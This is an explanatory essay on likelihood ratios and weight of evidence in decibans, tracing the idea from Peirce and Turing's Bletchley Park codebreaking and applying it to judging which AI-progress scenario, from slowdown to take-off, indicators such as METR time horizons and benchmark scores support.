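# Likelihood ratios as a measure of what AI indicators tell us

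## What does a likelihood ratio say about an AI indicator?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, an entry in an online guide to mathematics, explains it with a murder mystery. There is a 25% chance that Professor Plum would have used a knife if he were the killer, and a 5% chance that Mrs. White would have if she were. Finding a knife therefore favours Plum over White by a ratio of 5. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret test results, forensic scientists use them in court, and intelligence analysts have tried using them to assess warnings of war.

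The same arithmetic applies to forecasts about AI. People follow benchmark scores, company revenues and accidents to learn which of several possible futures is arriving. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five such futures for policymakers, and suggests they ask how they would know which one they were moving towards and what they would have to measure. Two of the five are convenient to compare. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 skilled people still do open-ended work better than AI does. In "Take-Off", automated AI research speeds up progress so much that from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

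A scenario is a description of how AI might develop, treated as a hypothesis that competes with others. An indicator is something people observe to help them judge which scenario is coming true. One example is the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A reading is the value an indicator takes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR's reading for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. It also counts as a reading when a milestone people were watching for fails to arrive by a certain date, because they learn something from its absence.

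Likelihood here means the probability of a reading, assuming a given scenario is true. This is narrower than its everyday meaning, which is simply probability.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

One possible milestone is for METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach 40 hours, a full working week, by the end of 2027. A forecaster might give this a 60% chance if the world is heading for fast progress and a 15% chance if it is heading for slow progress (the numbers are illustrative). If the milestone is reached, the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, in favour of fast progress. If it is missed, the likelihoods are 40% and 85%, and the ratio is about 0.47, which favours slow progress by a little over 2 to 1, so for this forecaster reaching the milestone would be stronger evidence than missing it.

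To get from there to a view about the future takes Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one scenario against another are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other, so 25% against 75% makes odds of 1 to 3. Prior odds are the odds before the forecaster takes the reading into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

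The proof takes two lines. Write F for fast progress, S for slow progress, E for the reading, and P(E | F) for the probability of E given F. The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, and it makes no difference which comes first. Hence

P(F | E) × P(E) = P(F) × P(E | F), and P(S | E) × P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S)

Dividing the left-hand equation by the right-hand one gives

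P(F | E) / P(S | E) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | S)]

P(E) has dropped out, so nobody has to work out how probable the reading was across every possible future. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good derives the same formula and recalls that Alan Turing used the ratio for wartime codebreaking in 1941 and called it a "factor". Statisticians now mostly call it a Bayes factor, and many reserve "likelihood ratio" for hypotheses precise enough to fix the probability of every outcome.

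Now suppose the milestone arrives. The forecaster had given fast progress 25% and slow progress 75%, with no third possibility. Prior odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by 4, become 4 to 3, and odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Colleagues who accept the same ratio but start from different priors end up elsewhere:

| Prior probability of fast progress | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
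|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 4 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 25% | 1 : 3 | 4 | 4 : 3 | 57% |
| 75% | 3 : 1 | 4 | 12 : 1 | 92% |

The three forecasters agree completely about the evidence, yet one still thinks fast progress is unlikely and another is nearly sure of it. The same evidence raises their probabilities by 21, 32 and 17 percentage points, which is why percentage points are a poor measure of evidence. Good illustrates the problem with a rise of 25 points, which is a moderate change from 50%, means certainty from 75%, and is impossible from 90%.

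When the likelihood ratio is kept separate from the prior, people who disagree about the future can still discuss how strongly a reading supports one hypothesis over another. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research that relied on this separation. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, while a computer stored the current odds and did the multiplication. Zlotnick thought this reduced the influence of ego, because an analyst who supposes each hypothesis true in turn has no earlier opinion to defend. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the exact figure. Defenders replied that analysts disagree anyway, and that using numbers at least makes the disagreement visible. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate.

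Max H's essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives similar advice for arguments about AI, which is to work with the ratios and leave the priors aside. But it requires a forecaster to be able to "mentally inhabit a world where each hypothesis is just true", which is demanding. Even someone who finds Take-Off absurd has to think through what 2027 would look like if it were coming. This is harder than with coins and patients, which are familiar, because no one has lived through a take-off. Published descriptions of one also tend to be loose, which makes the likelihoods even harder to estimate.

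### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

P(E | F) is the probability of the reading given the scenario, and P(F | E) is the probability of the scenario given the reading. In the example above, P(E | F) was 60% for everybody, while P(F | E) was 31%, 57% or 92% depending on each person's prior. People often confuse the two, and the standard example comes from medicine.

The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Asked how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has the disease, the typical American physician answers 95% or 100%, according to the institute. The right answer is a little under 2%. If 1,000 people are tested, the one sick person will test positive along with about 50 healthy ones, so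 only about one positive in 51 is a real case. In odds form, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 100/5, or 20. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 50.

The test is also a good one, since a positive result multiplies the odds that a patient is sick by 20. The physicians mistake a fact about the test for a fact about the patient. They reason that because every sick person tests positive, anyone who tests positive must be sick.

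A forecaster would make this mistake about AI by concluding that a take-off is almost certainly under way because AI companies have record revenues and a take-off would almost certainly bring them. Even if a take-off had a 99% chance of bringing record revenues, it could still be improbable that one is under way, because the forecaster may have had good reason to start from a low prior and because slower AI progress would also bring record revenues.

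Forecasting surveys sometimes ask for P(F | E) directly, which is fine as long as readers know what the answer measures. METR (2025) put hypothetical results to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. One question supposed that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and asked how probable it was that the rate of AI progress would then more than triple. Planners want to know this probability, but it combines the respondent's prior with their view of the evidence, and the two are hard to separate. For example, two people might both answer 25%. If one of them previously gave such an acceleration a 10% chance, their odds rose from 1:9 to 1:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. If the other thought 25% all along, the result did not change their odds, so the implied ratio is 1. A survey can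 tell them apart only if it also asks for the earlier probability. For awkward cases, Zlotnick mentions the shortcut of asking what the odds would be now if they had been even before, because the posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio should also condition on everything relevant that we know. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not hear evidence of wife-beating in a murder trial, because men who beat their wives rarely go on to kill them. But the court also knows that somebody killed the wife. In *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, Good (2003) includes that fact and uses Dershowitz's own statistics to calculate odds of about 10 to 1 that a husband who had beaten her about once a year was the killer, before considering any other evidence. Arguments about AI from the record of past technologies can fail in the same way. "Most technologies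 with this much investment behind them do not transform the economy" may well be true, but it leaves out everything else known about AI.

### Diagnostic between which rivals?

Analysts call evidence "diagnostic" when it helps to tell hypotheses apart. Zlotnick defines it as evidence that is more likely to appear under one hypothesis than under another. If a foreign army is twice as likely to send troops to a border when it plans a war as when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the deployment is diagnostic. Whether evidence is diagnostic therefore depends on which hypotheses are being compared. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter from Richards Heuer's CIA manual *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is.

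How much an AI indicator tells a forecaster also depends on which possibilities the forecaster is comparing. The Government Office for Science sorts its scenarios into three paths for AI capability: progress slows, continues or takes off. On the slow path, AI systems in 2030 complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. If progress continues, they complete tasks of a month or longer, and after a take-off they can pursue goals over any length of time. Suppose that in 2030 AI systems regularly finish month-long software projects. Plausible likelihoods for that observation are 5% if progress had slowed, 90% if it had continued and 95% if it had taken off. The likelihood ratio of take-off to slowdown is 19, which is strong evidence for a take-off. The ratio of take-off to continued progress is only 1.06, which is almost no evidence. The share of code that AI writes would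 be a worse indicator for almost any of these comparisons, because AI writes nearly all code in 2030 even on the slow path.

The arithmetic is nearly the same with three candidates. A forecaster multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose the priors were 40% for slowdown, 40% for continued progress and 20% for take-off. After the month-long projects, they become about 4%, 63% and 33%. A forecaster who had compared take-off only with slowdown would have expected a much bigger rise in the probability of take-off from the ratio of 19. Most of the probability taken from slowdown went to continued progress, which made the reading almost as likely as take-off did and started from a higher prior.

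This calculation needs scenarios that are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The Government Office for Science warns that its own scenarios don't meet this requirement, because the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another. They would need firmer boundaries before anyone could attach likelihoods to them.

The competing hypotheses can also change as evidence comes in. Zlotnick imagines a great power that threatens a small neighbour and finally invades it. The movement of troops to the border was weak evidence of invasion at the time, though it seems an obvious warning in hindsight. Weeks of threats and military alerts had already ruled out a peaceful outcome, so the remaining alternative to invasion was extreme pressure short of war, and a government applying that pressure would also move troops. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and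 the most dramatic report of the crisis barely changed the odds of invasion.

### Priors and stakes

A likelihood ratio has to be combined with a prior, and priors about AI differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people on when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. A single indicator reading is unlikely to bring groups that far apart to the same conclusion.

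There is also no agreed source for a prior. Good gives an example from criminal law, where the initial probability that the accused is guilty is far smaller if one regards them as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. Forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to start from the record of all new technologies or from electricity and the steam engine. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. Some published figures can be mistaken for priors. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes results from the same institute's expert panel, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles a rapid-progress scenario, and that 28% will choose a slow one. These figures are predictions of how the panel will vote, not probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who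 was certain of moderate progress could give the same numbers if they expected colleagues to disagree about which scenario the world resembled.

A likelihood ratio also leaves out the stakes. Good insists that the weight of evidence should depend on probabilities alone, and that gains and losses matter only afterwards, when people decide what to do. If being caught unprepared by fast progress would be ten times as bad for an organisation as preparing for fast progress that never came, it should prepare whenever its probability of fast progress is above about 9%. With a prior of 10%, it should already have started, and the milestone in the worked example, which would raise that probability to 31%, would not change its decision. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. An organisation with a prior of 25% would then wait, and start preparing if the milestone arrived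 and raised its probability to 57%.

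## Why is evidence weighed on a logarithmic scale?

Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes long calculations awkward. They also look lopsided. A ratio of 4 and a ratio of 1/4 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, yet 4 is three units above 1 and 1/4 is only three quarters of a unit below it. Logarithms remove both problems. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Bayes' rule becomes

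log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive when the reading favours the first hypothesis, negative when it favours the rival, and zero when the likelihood ratio is 1. The usual unit is the deciban, and the weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Logarithms to base 2 give the weight in bits, so a ratio of 2 has a weight of 1 bit, or about 3 decibans.

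Reaching a METR time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2027 would add 6.0 decibans of evidence for fast progress, and missing it would subtract 3.3. A forecaster with prior odds of 1 to 3 starts at −4.8 decibans. Reaching the milestone would move them to 1.2 decibans, or odds of 4 to 3, the same result as before.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Bits | A prior of 50% becomes | A prior of 5% becomes |
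|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5/4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 56% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 67% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 80% | 17% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 91% | 34% |
| 20 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 51% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 99% | 84% |

I. J. Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness they can hear. This was his impression from experience, not an experimental result. Month-long AI software projects in 2030 would supply nearly 13 decibans of evidence for a take-off over a slowdown, but only about 0.2, well below Good's threshold, for a take-off over continued progress.

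### From Peirce to Bletchley Park

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, before there was a unit for it. He wrote that belief should be proportional to the weight of evidence, meaning that two independent arguments should together produce the sum of the beliefs that each would produce alone. Since the odds multiply when independent arguments are combined, Peirce concluded that belief should follow the logarithm of the odds.

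Peirce did not trust this method. He imagined hiding one bean from a bag and guessing its colour by drawing others and putting them back. Twenty black beans in a row would be a good reason to expect a black one. After 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, the surplus of black beans is still twenty, but there is little reason to expect either colour. Adding goes wrong here because the draws all depend on the mixture in the bag, so they are not independent arguments about the hidden bean.

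*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2017) traces the still older use of the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. Alan Turing seems to have worked the method out for himself at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He replied "I suppose so" when Good, then his statistical assistant, remarked that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

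Turing used logarithms in codebreaking because a single problem could involve thousands of ratios. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret until 2012, illustrates the method by using invented statistics to calculate the odds that a man died of heart failure. One man in five dies this way, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Turing could add the three weights because he assumed that, given the cause of death, none of these facts made another more likely.

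*The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes the main wartime use, which was against the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. Operators chose three wheels from eight and put them in order, which gave 336 possible arrangements. One of Bletchley's codebreaking machines would have needed about 112 hours to test them all. A paper-and-pencil method called Banburismus could often identify the right-hand wheel, leaving 42 arrangements.

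Codebreakers slid one intercepted message along another and looked for places where the same letter appeared in both. Letters match about one time in 17 at a correct alignment, where the machine was at the same setting for both stretches of text, and about one time in 26 at a wrong one. Each match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 26/17 and adds about 1.8 decibans for the alignment, while each mismatch subtracts about 0.09. Messages ran to 200 letters at most, and a correct alignment of that length would typically produce 12 matches and 188 mismatches, which add up to less than 5 decibans, a ratio of about 3. That was too little to rely on, so Turing devised a scoring system that gave credit for several matching letters in a row.

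Turing called a ratio of 10 a "ban", after the town of Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for the work. A deciban is a tenth of a ban. Codebreakers recorded scores to a tenth of a deciban until Good suggested rounding to the nearest half-deciban. According to Zabell, this halved the time Banburismus took.

None of this was public when Good published a book on weighing evidence in 1950. In it, he credited Turing with the unit and compared it to the decibel, but did not mention Banbury. Good first spoke publicly about working at Bletchley in 1976, and *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) explained where the unit's name came from.

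### A loaded die, throw by throw

Good's simplest example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six one third of the time. A six has a probability of 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so the ratio is 2 and the weight is 3.0 decibans for loading. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair. That makes a ratio of 4/5, or −1.0 deciban. Here are six possible throws, starting from even odds (the totals are rounded):

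| Throw | Result | Weight in decibans | Running total | Ratio so far | Probability that the die is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 3 | 6 | +3.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 5 | −1.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 5 | 1 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | +3.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 80% |

Three ordinary throws almost cancel a six. Someone who wrote down only the sixes would eventually become convinced that a fair die was loaded.

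If ten throws out of twenty are sixes, the total is 20.4 decibans, a ratio of about 110. A conventional significance test would instead give the probability that a fair die produces ten or more sixes, which is about 1 in 1,670. Reading this as odds of 1,670 to 1 against a fair die would overstate the evidence about fifteenfold. Even the loaded die produces exactly ten sixes in only about 5% of sets of twenty throws. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder argue that significance tests were never suited to measuring evidence, because their purpose is to support decisions such as rejecting a hypothesis.

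### Why the ratio?

One could build many other measures from the same probabilities, but Good defends the likelihood ratio with two requirements. First, the weight of evidence for a hypothesis should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In a trial, these are the probabilities of the evidence given guilt and given innocence, and Good could not see what else would be relevant. Second, the hypothesis's final probability should depend only on its initial probability and the weight of evidence.

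If two pieces of evidence have the same weight, anyone who starts from a given prior must reach the same posterior with either one. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the two pieces must have the same likelihood ratio.

Good's derivation also needs the converse, that equal ratios always mean equal weights. Likelihoods of 60% and 15%, for example, should count the same as 4% and 1%. He gets this by assuming continuity, roughly that a tiny change in the probabilities makes only a tiny change in the weight. Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2012), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, report two objections. The assumption requires probabilities that can take every value in a range, which rules out a case as simple as an urn with a fixed number of balls, and it has no obvious connection with what we mean by evidence. They replace it with the more natural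 assumption that when two pieces of evidence bear on the same hypothesis, the one that leaves it more probable supports it more. Likelihoods of 60% and 15% leave the hypothesis exactly as probable as 4% and 1% do, so they must give equal support.

The logarithm comes from one more requirement, that the weight of two readings together should equal the weight of the first plus the weight of the second once the first is known. Likelihood ratios multiply, so taking their logarithms makes the weights add, and only the unit is left to choose.

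### Rival measures

Philosophers of science have proposed other measures of how far evidence E supports hypothesis H. Two of the simplest are the difference P(H | E) − P(H) and the probability ratio P(H | E)/P(H). Good's example of the 25-point rise is an argument against using the difference, because a rise from 50% to 75% requires a likelihood ratio of 3, while a rise from 75% to 100% requires an infinite one. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* also rejects the probability ratio. A proof that raised a hypothesis's probability from 95% to 100%, for instance, would have a probability ratio of only about 1.05.

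Measuring evidence by the difference or ratio between probabilities has another weakness. Suppose the first two throws of the die are both sixes. The first raises the probability of loading from 50% to 67%, and the second raises it from 67% to 80%. The difference falls from 17 points to 13, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.2. By either measure, the second six is weaker evidence than the first, although a six has the same likelihoods on both throws.

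Defenders of the probability ratio have a good reply, based on a proof by Crupi and his co-authors that the choice between it and the likelihood ratio depends on one axiom. The likelihood ratio follows from modularity, the principle that an independent piece of evidence should count the same whether or not we already know the other evidence. The probability ratio violates this principle in the example of the two sixes. It follows instead from the "law of likelihood", the principle that a reading supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the reading is more probable under it. The philosopher Peter Milne, who argues for the logarithm of the probability ratio, accepts this law.

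When Good's measure compares each hypothesis with its negation, it can give more support to a hypothesis under which the evidence was less likely. In the example of the month-long software projects, the likelihoods are 5% under slowdown, 90% under continued progress and 95% under take-off, and the priors are 40%, 40% and 20%. Slowdown and continued progress have equal priors, so the probability of the projects without take-off is the average of 5% and 90%, or 47.5%. The likelihood ratio for take-off against its negation is therefore 95/47.5, or 2.0. The same calculation for continued progress gives 90/35, or about 2.6. Continued progress gets more support because its main alternative is slowdown, under which the projects were very unlikely, whereas the alternatives to take-off include continued progress, under which they were very likely.

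This disagreement disappears when a forecaster compares two named scenarios. Dividing the probability ratio for take-off by the one for continued progress gives 1.06, which equals their likelihood ratio. Good states the same identity in logarithms. It is therefore better to ask how strongly an AI indicator's reading favours take-off over continued progress than how strongly it supports take-off.

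Other philosophers are pluralists, who accept more than one measure. The difference in probability does suit some purposes. Someone holding a ticket that pays $100 if a take-off happens gains about $17 in expected value when its probability rises from 50% to 67%, but only $4.50 when it rises from 5% to 9.5%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, with a likelihood ratio of 2, so the difference measures how much the news raises the ticket's value rather than how strong the evidence is.

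### Evidence without priors

Likelihoodists accept the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence but don't think that using it commits anyone to a prior. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965, and the statistician A. W. F. Edwards endorsed it in 1972. For likelihoodists, evidence is always contrastive. As Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* explains, we can use the law to judge whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, but not whether it supports either of them on its own.

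The statistician Richard Royall defended this position by separating three questions: how to interpret an observation as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. He argued that only the first can be answered with likelihoods alone. He suggested treating a ratio of 8 (9 decibans) as fairly strong evidence and 32 (15 decibans) as strong. The philosopher Elliott Sober is more willing to use priors when there is good evidence for them, such as the known frequency of a disease.

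The position is attractive for AI forecasting, where nobody agrees on the priors, but it limits what forecasters can calculate. A likelihoodist can accept the ratios of 19 for take-off over slowdown and 1.06 for take-off over continued progress, but not the ratio of 2.0 for take-off over its negation, because the 47.5% used to calculate it depends on the priors of the other two scenarios.

A harder problem is that a hypothesis can fit the evidence perfectly and still be absurd. Suppose that, after the six throws in the table, someone suggests that a trickster rigged the die to land on 6, 2, 6, 5, 1 and 6 in that order. The rigging makes this sequence certain, while a fair die has a 1 in 46,656 chance of producing it, so the evidence favours the trickster by nearly 47 decibans. Likelihoodists accept this, but say it is a claim about the evidence and not about what to believe. A Bayesian can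 add that the trickster might have chosen any of 46,656 sequences, so before the throws each deserved only a tiny share of whatever probability we gave to trickery. If the shares were equal, the ratio exactly cancels this penalty, and trickery is no more probable relative to a fair die than it was at the start. An AI scenario written in 2027 to fit everything that has happened so far has the same advantage as the trickster hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio alone cannot correct for it.

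## Why does a reading that every scenario predicts change nothing?

The trickster hypothesis gained nearly 47 decibans because that exact sequence of throws was so improbable with a fair die. If the sequence had had the same probability, c, under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio would have been c/c, which is 1 whatever c is. The posterior odds would then have equalled the prior odds, and the weight of evidence would have been zero.

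A reading that has the same probability c under every scenario favours none of them, whether c is large or small. Some AI company will almost certainly release a better model next year under any scenario, so the release won't favour one scenario over another. If the head of a leading company resigned over a private scandal, and this had only a 1% chance under every scenario, it wouldn't favour any of them either, even if it led the news for a week.

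The fact that a scenario predicted an event is not yet evidence for the scenario, because it provides only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A forecaster also has to ask how likely the event was under the rival scenario. An event can support a scenario even if it was improbable under that scenario. If the event had a 10% chance under one scenario and a 1% chance under its rival, the ratio is 10 in favor of the first, although nobody would say that either had predicted it.

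### Updating over several scenarios

The calculation for slowdown, continued progress and take-off works for any list of mutually exclusive scenarios, S₁ to Sₙ, that covers every possibility. If Lᵢ is the likelihood of the reading E under scenario Sᵢ, then

P(Sᵢ | E) = P(Sᵢ) × Lᵢ / P(E), where P(E) = P(S₁) × L₁ + … + P(Sₙ) × Lₙ

P(E) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. A scenario becomes more probable if its likelihood is above this average and less probable if it is below. When every likelihood equals c, the average is also c, so the probabilities don't change.

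Near-equality has almost the same effect. Suppose a forecaster gives equal priors to take-off, slowdown and continued progress, and watches whether AI companies spend more on data centres next year than this year. All three scenarios make a rise very likely (the likelihoods are invented):

| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood of a rise | Posterior after a rise | Likelihood of no rise | Posterior after no rise |
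|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 33% | 95% | 34% | 5% | 22% |
| Slowdown | 33% | 90% | 32% | 10% | 43% |
| Continued progress | 33% | 92% | 33% | 8% | 35% |

Spending has a 95% chance of rising under take-off and a 90% chance under slowdown, so a rise barely changes the probabilities of the two scenarios. The chances of no rise are 5% and 10%, so if spending fails to rise, slowdown becomes twice as probable as take-off. This more informative reading has less than an 8% chance of occurring, which matters for the indicator's expected weight of evidence.

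The month-long software projects separated take-off from slowdown but barely from continued progress. Another reading might favor take-off without distinguishing between the other two scenarios. Suppose that by the end of 2028 a leading company runs its research with no human researchers, and that this had a 30% chance in a take-off and a 1% chance in each of the other two scenarios. From equal priors, take-off would rise to 94%, while slowdown and continued progress would fall to 3% each. Two people arguing over whether progress would slow or continue would probably both be wrong, and the reading would not favor either view over the other.

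### Conservation of expected evidence

If an event would raise a scenario's probability, its absence must lower it. To see why, write F for fast progress and E for the event. Fast progress can be true together with the event or without it, so

P(F) = P(F | E) × P(E) + P(F | not E) × P(not E)

So the prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each reading is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers being averaged, so if one posterior is above the prior, the other must be below it. This is an instance of the law of total expectation. In discussions of forecasting, people call it conservation of expected evidence, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

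The forecaster who gave fast progress a 25% chance has an overall probability of 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 15%, or about 26%, of seeing METR's 40-hour milestone reached. Reaching it would raise their probability of fast progress by 32 points, to 57%, and missing it would lower that probability by 11 points, to 14%. The rise would be nearly three times as large as the fall but only about a third as probable, so the expected change is zero.

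It follows that nobody can expect new evidence, on average, to move their view in a particular direction. A forecaster who is sure that next year's models will make them think a take-off is more likely should already think it more likely. When someone is already confident in a theory, a successful prediction can raise their confidence only a little, but a failed one can lower it much more.

Yudkowsky illustrates what happens when people ignore the rule with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, they concluded she was guilty, and they concluded the same if she was calm. Someone could argue about AI in the same way, treating a powerful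 new model as a sign of take-off and a long gap between releases as a sign that companies are hiding one. Either argument may sound reasonable alone, but the two readings cannot both make a take-off more probable. People at any one trial would have heard only half of the reasoning, which Yudkowsky says is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

How much an event's absence counts against a hypothesis depends on how probable the event would be if the hypothesis were true. Downey gives the example of unicorns in *Absence of Evidence*. People have explored most of the world's land and would probably have found a unicorn if any existed, so the lack of sightings is strong evidence against them. By contrast, if a take-off had only a 5% chance of producing some milestone this year, a year without that milestone is hardly any evidence against a take-off.

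### Newman's fast and slow scenarios

In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, to find out which indicators would distinguish the two. The slow scenario was the slowest he could make a good argument for, excluding catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In it, AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035. The fast scenario was the fastest he found believable, and even there he had trouble imagining AI that capable before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

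| Indicator | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-specified benchmarks | Ever more impressive | Ever more impressive, possibly superhuman |
| Tasks without clear right answers | Training methods struggle to extend to them | Training methods extend to them |
| Agents that pursue a goal for hours | Mostly poor results, even after 2030 | Widely used from 2026 |
| Resistance to trickery and scams | Remains a problem | Improves along with reasoning |
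| Adoption | Uneven, as users look for pieces of work to hand over | Spreads beyond early adopters, as AI adapts to the job |
| Spending on data centres | Perhaps a temporary pullback | Keeps growing geometrically |
| Major technical breakthroughs | One every few years | At least one a year |

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

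Models get high benchmark scores in both scenarios because of how companies train them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that a model can attempt a problem many times while a computer checks the answers and rewards the successes. This works well for maths and coding. In the slow scenario, the gains don't carry over to work that a computer can't check, which limits how much AI raises productivity. If AI instantly did half of someone's job, they would finish the whole job only twice as fast.

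FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. Every answer is a number or other short expression, which makes grading easy. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* warned that such problems require different skills from a mathematician's usual work. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score was 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% after the release of OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of the year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier.

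A forecaster who records only that scores rose impressively learns almost nothing about which of Newman's scenarios is coming true. They learn a little more from the speed of the rise. In the slow scenario, o3's results were partly a mirage, and Newman listed unambiguously superhuman scores as a possible sign of the fast path. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. If a score above 90% by then had a 60% chance on the fast path and a 30% chance on the slow one, reaching it would add 3 decibans of evidence for the fast path. How much the forecaster learns from the same score depends on how precisely they define the reading.

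Further FrontierMath scores will do little to help us distinguish between scenarios, because every scenario now predicts a score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a successor, a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. A high score would be a greater achievement, but it would again come from work with clear right answers, which AI does well in both of Newman's scenarios.

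### Tasks without clear right answers

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) tested models on tasks that need judgement as well as on tasks with checkable answers. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

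Wiblin describes how AI performed, as of July 2026, on tests that come closer to whole jobs, and sums up the trend as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". AA-Briefcase sets a month of office work with thousands of messy files, and the best model fully completed about 3% of tasks. An AI manager at a real café in Stockholm found suppliers and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

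Newman's fast scenario includes an awkward period in which AI is superhuman at well-defined maths and coding but still limited at things like setting a research agenda, so poor judgement doesn't rule out the fast path. In 2025, brilliant maths with poor judgement fitted both scenarios. By late 2026 it fits the fast one less well, since nearly all the indicators should have moved by now on that path. Suppose the chance that models would still fall short of people on tasks that need judgement was 50% on the fast path and 90% on the slow one. Observing that they do fall short then adds about 2.6 decibans for the slow path. If they had caught up, the likelihoods would have been 50% and 10%, and the reading would have added 7 decibans for the fast path.

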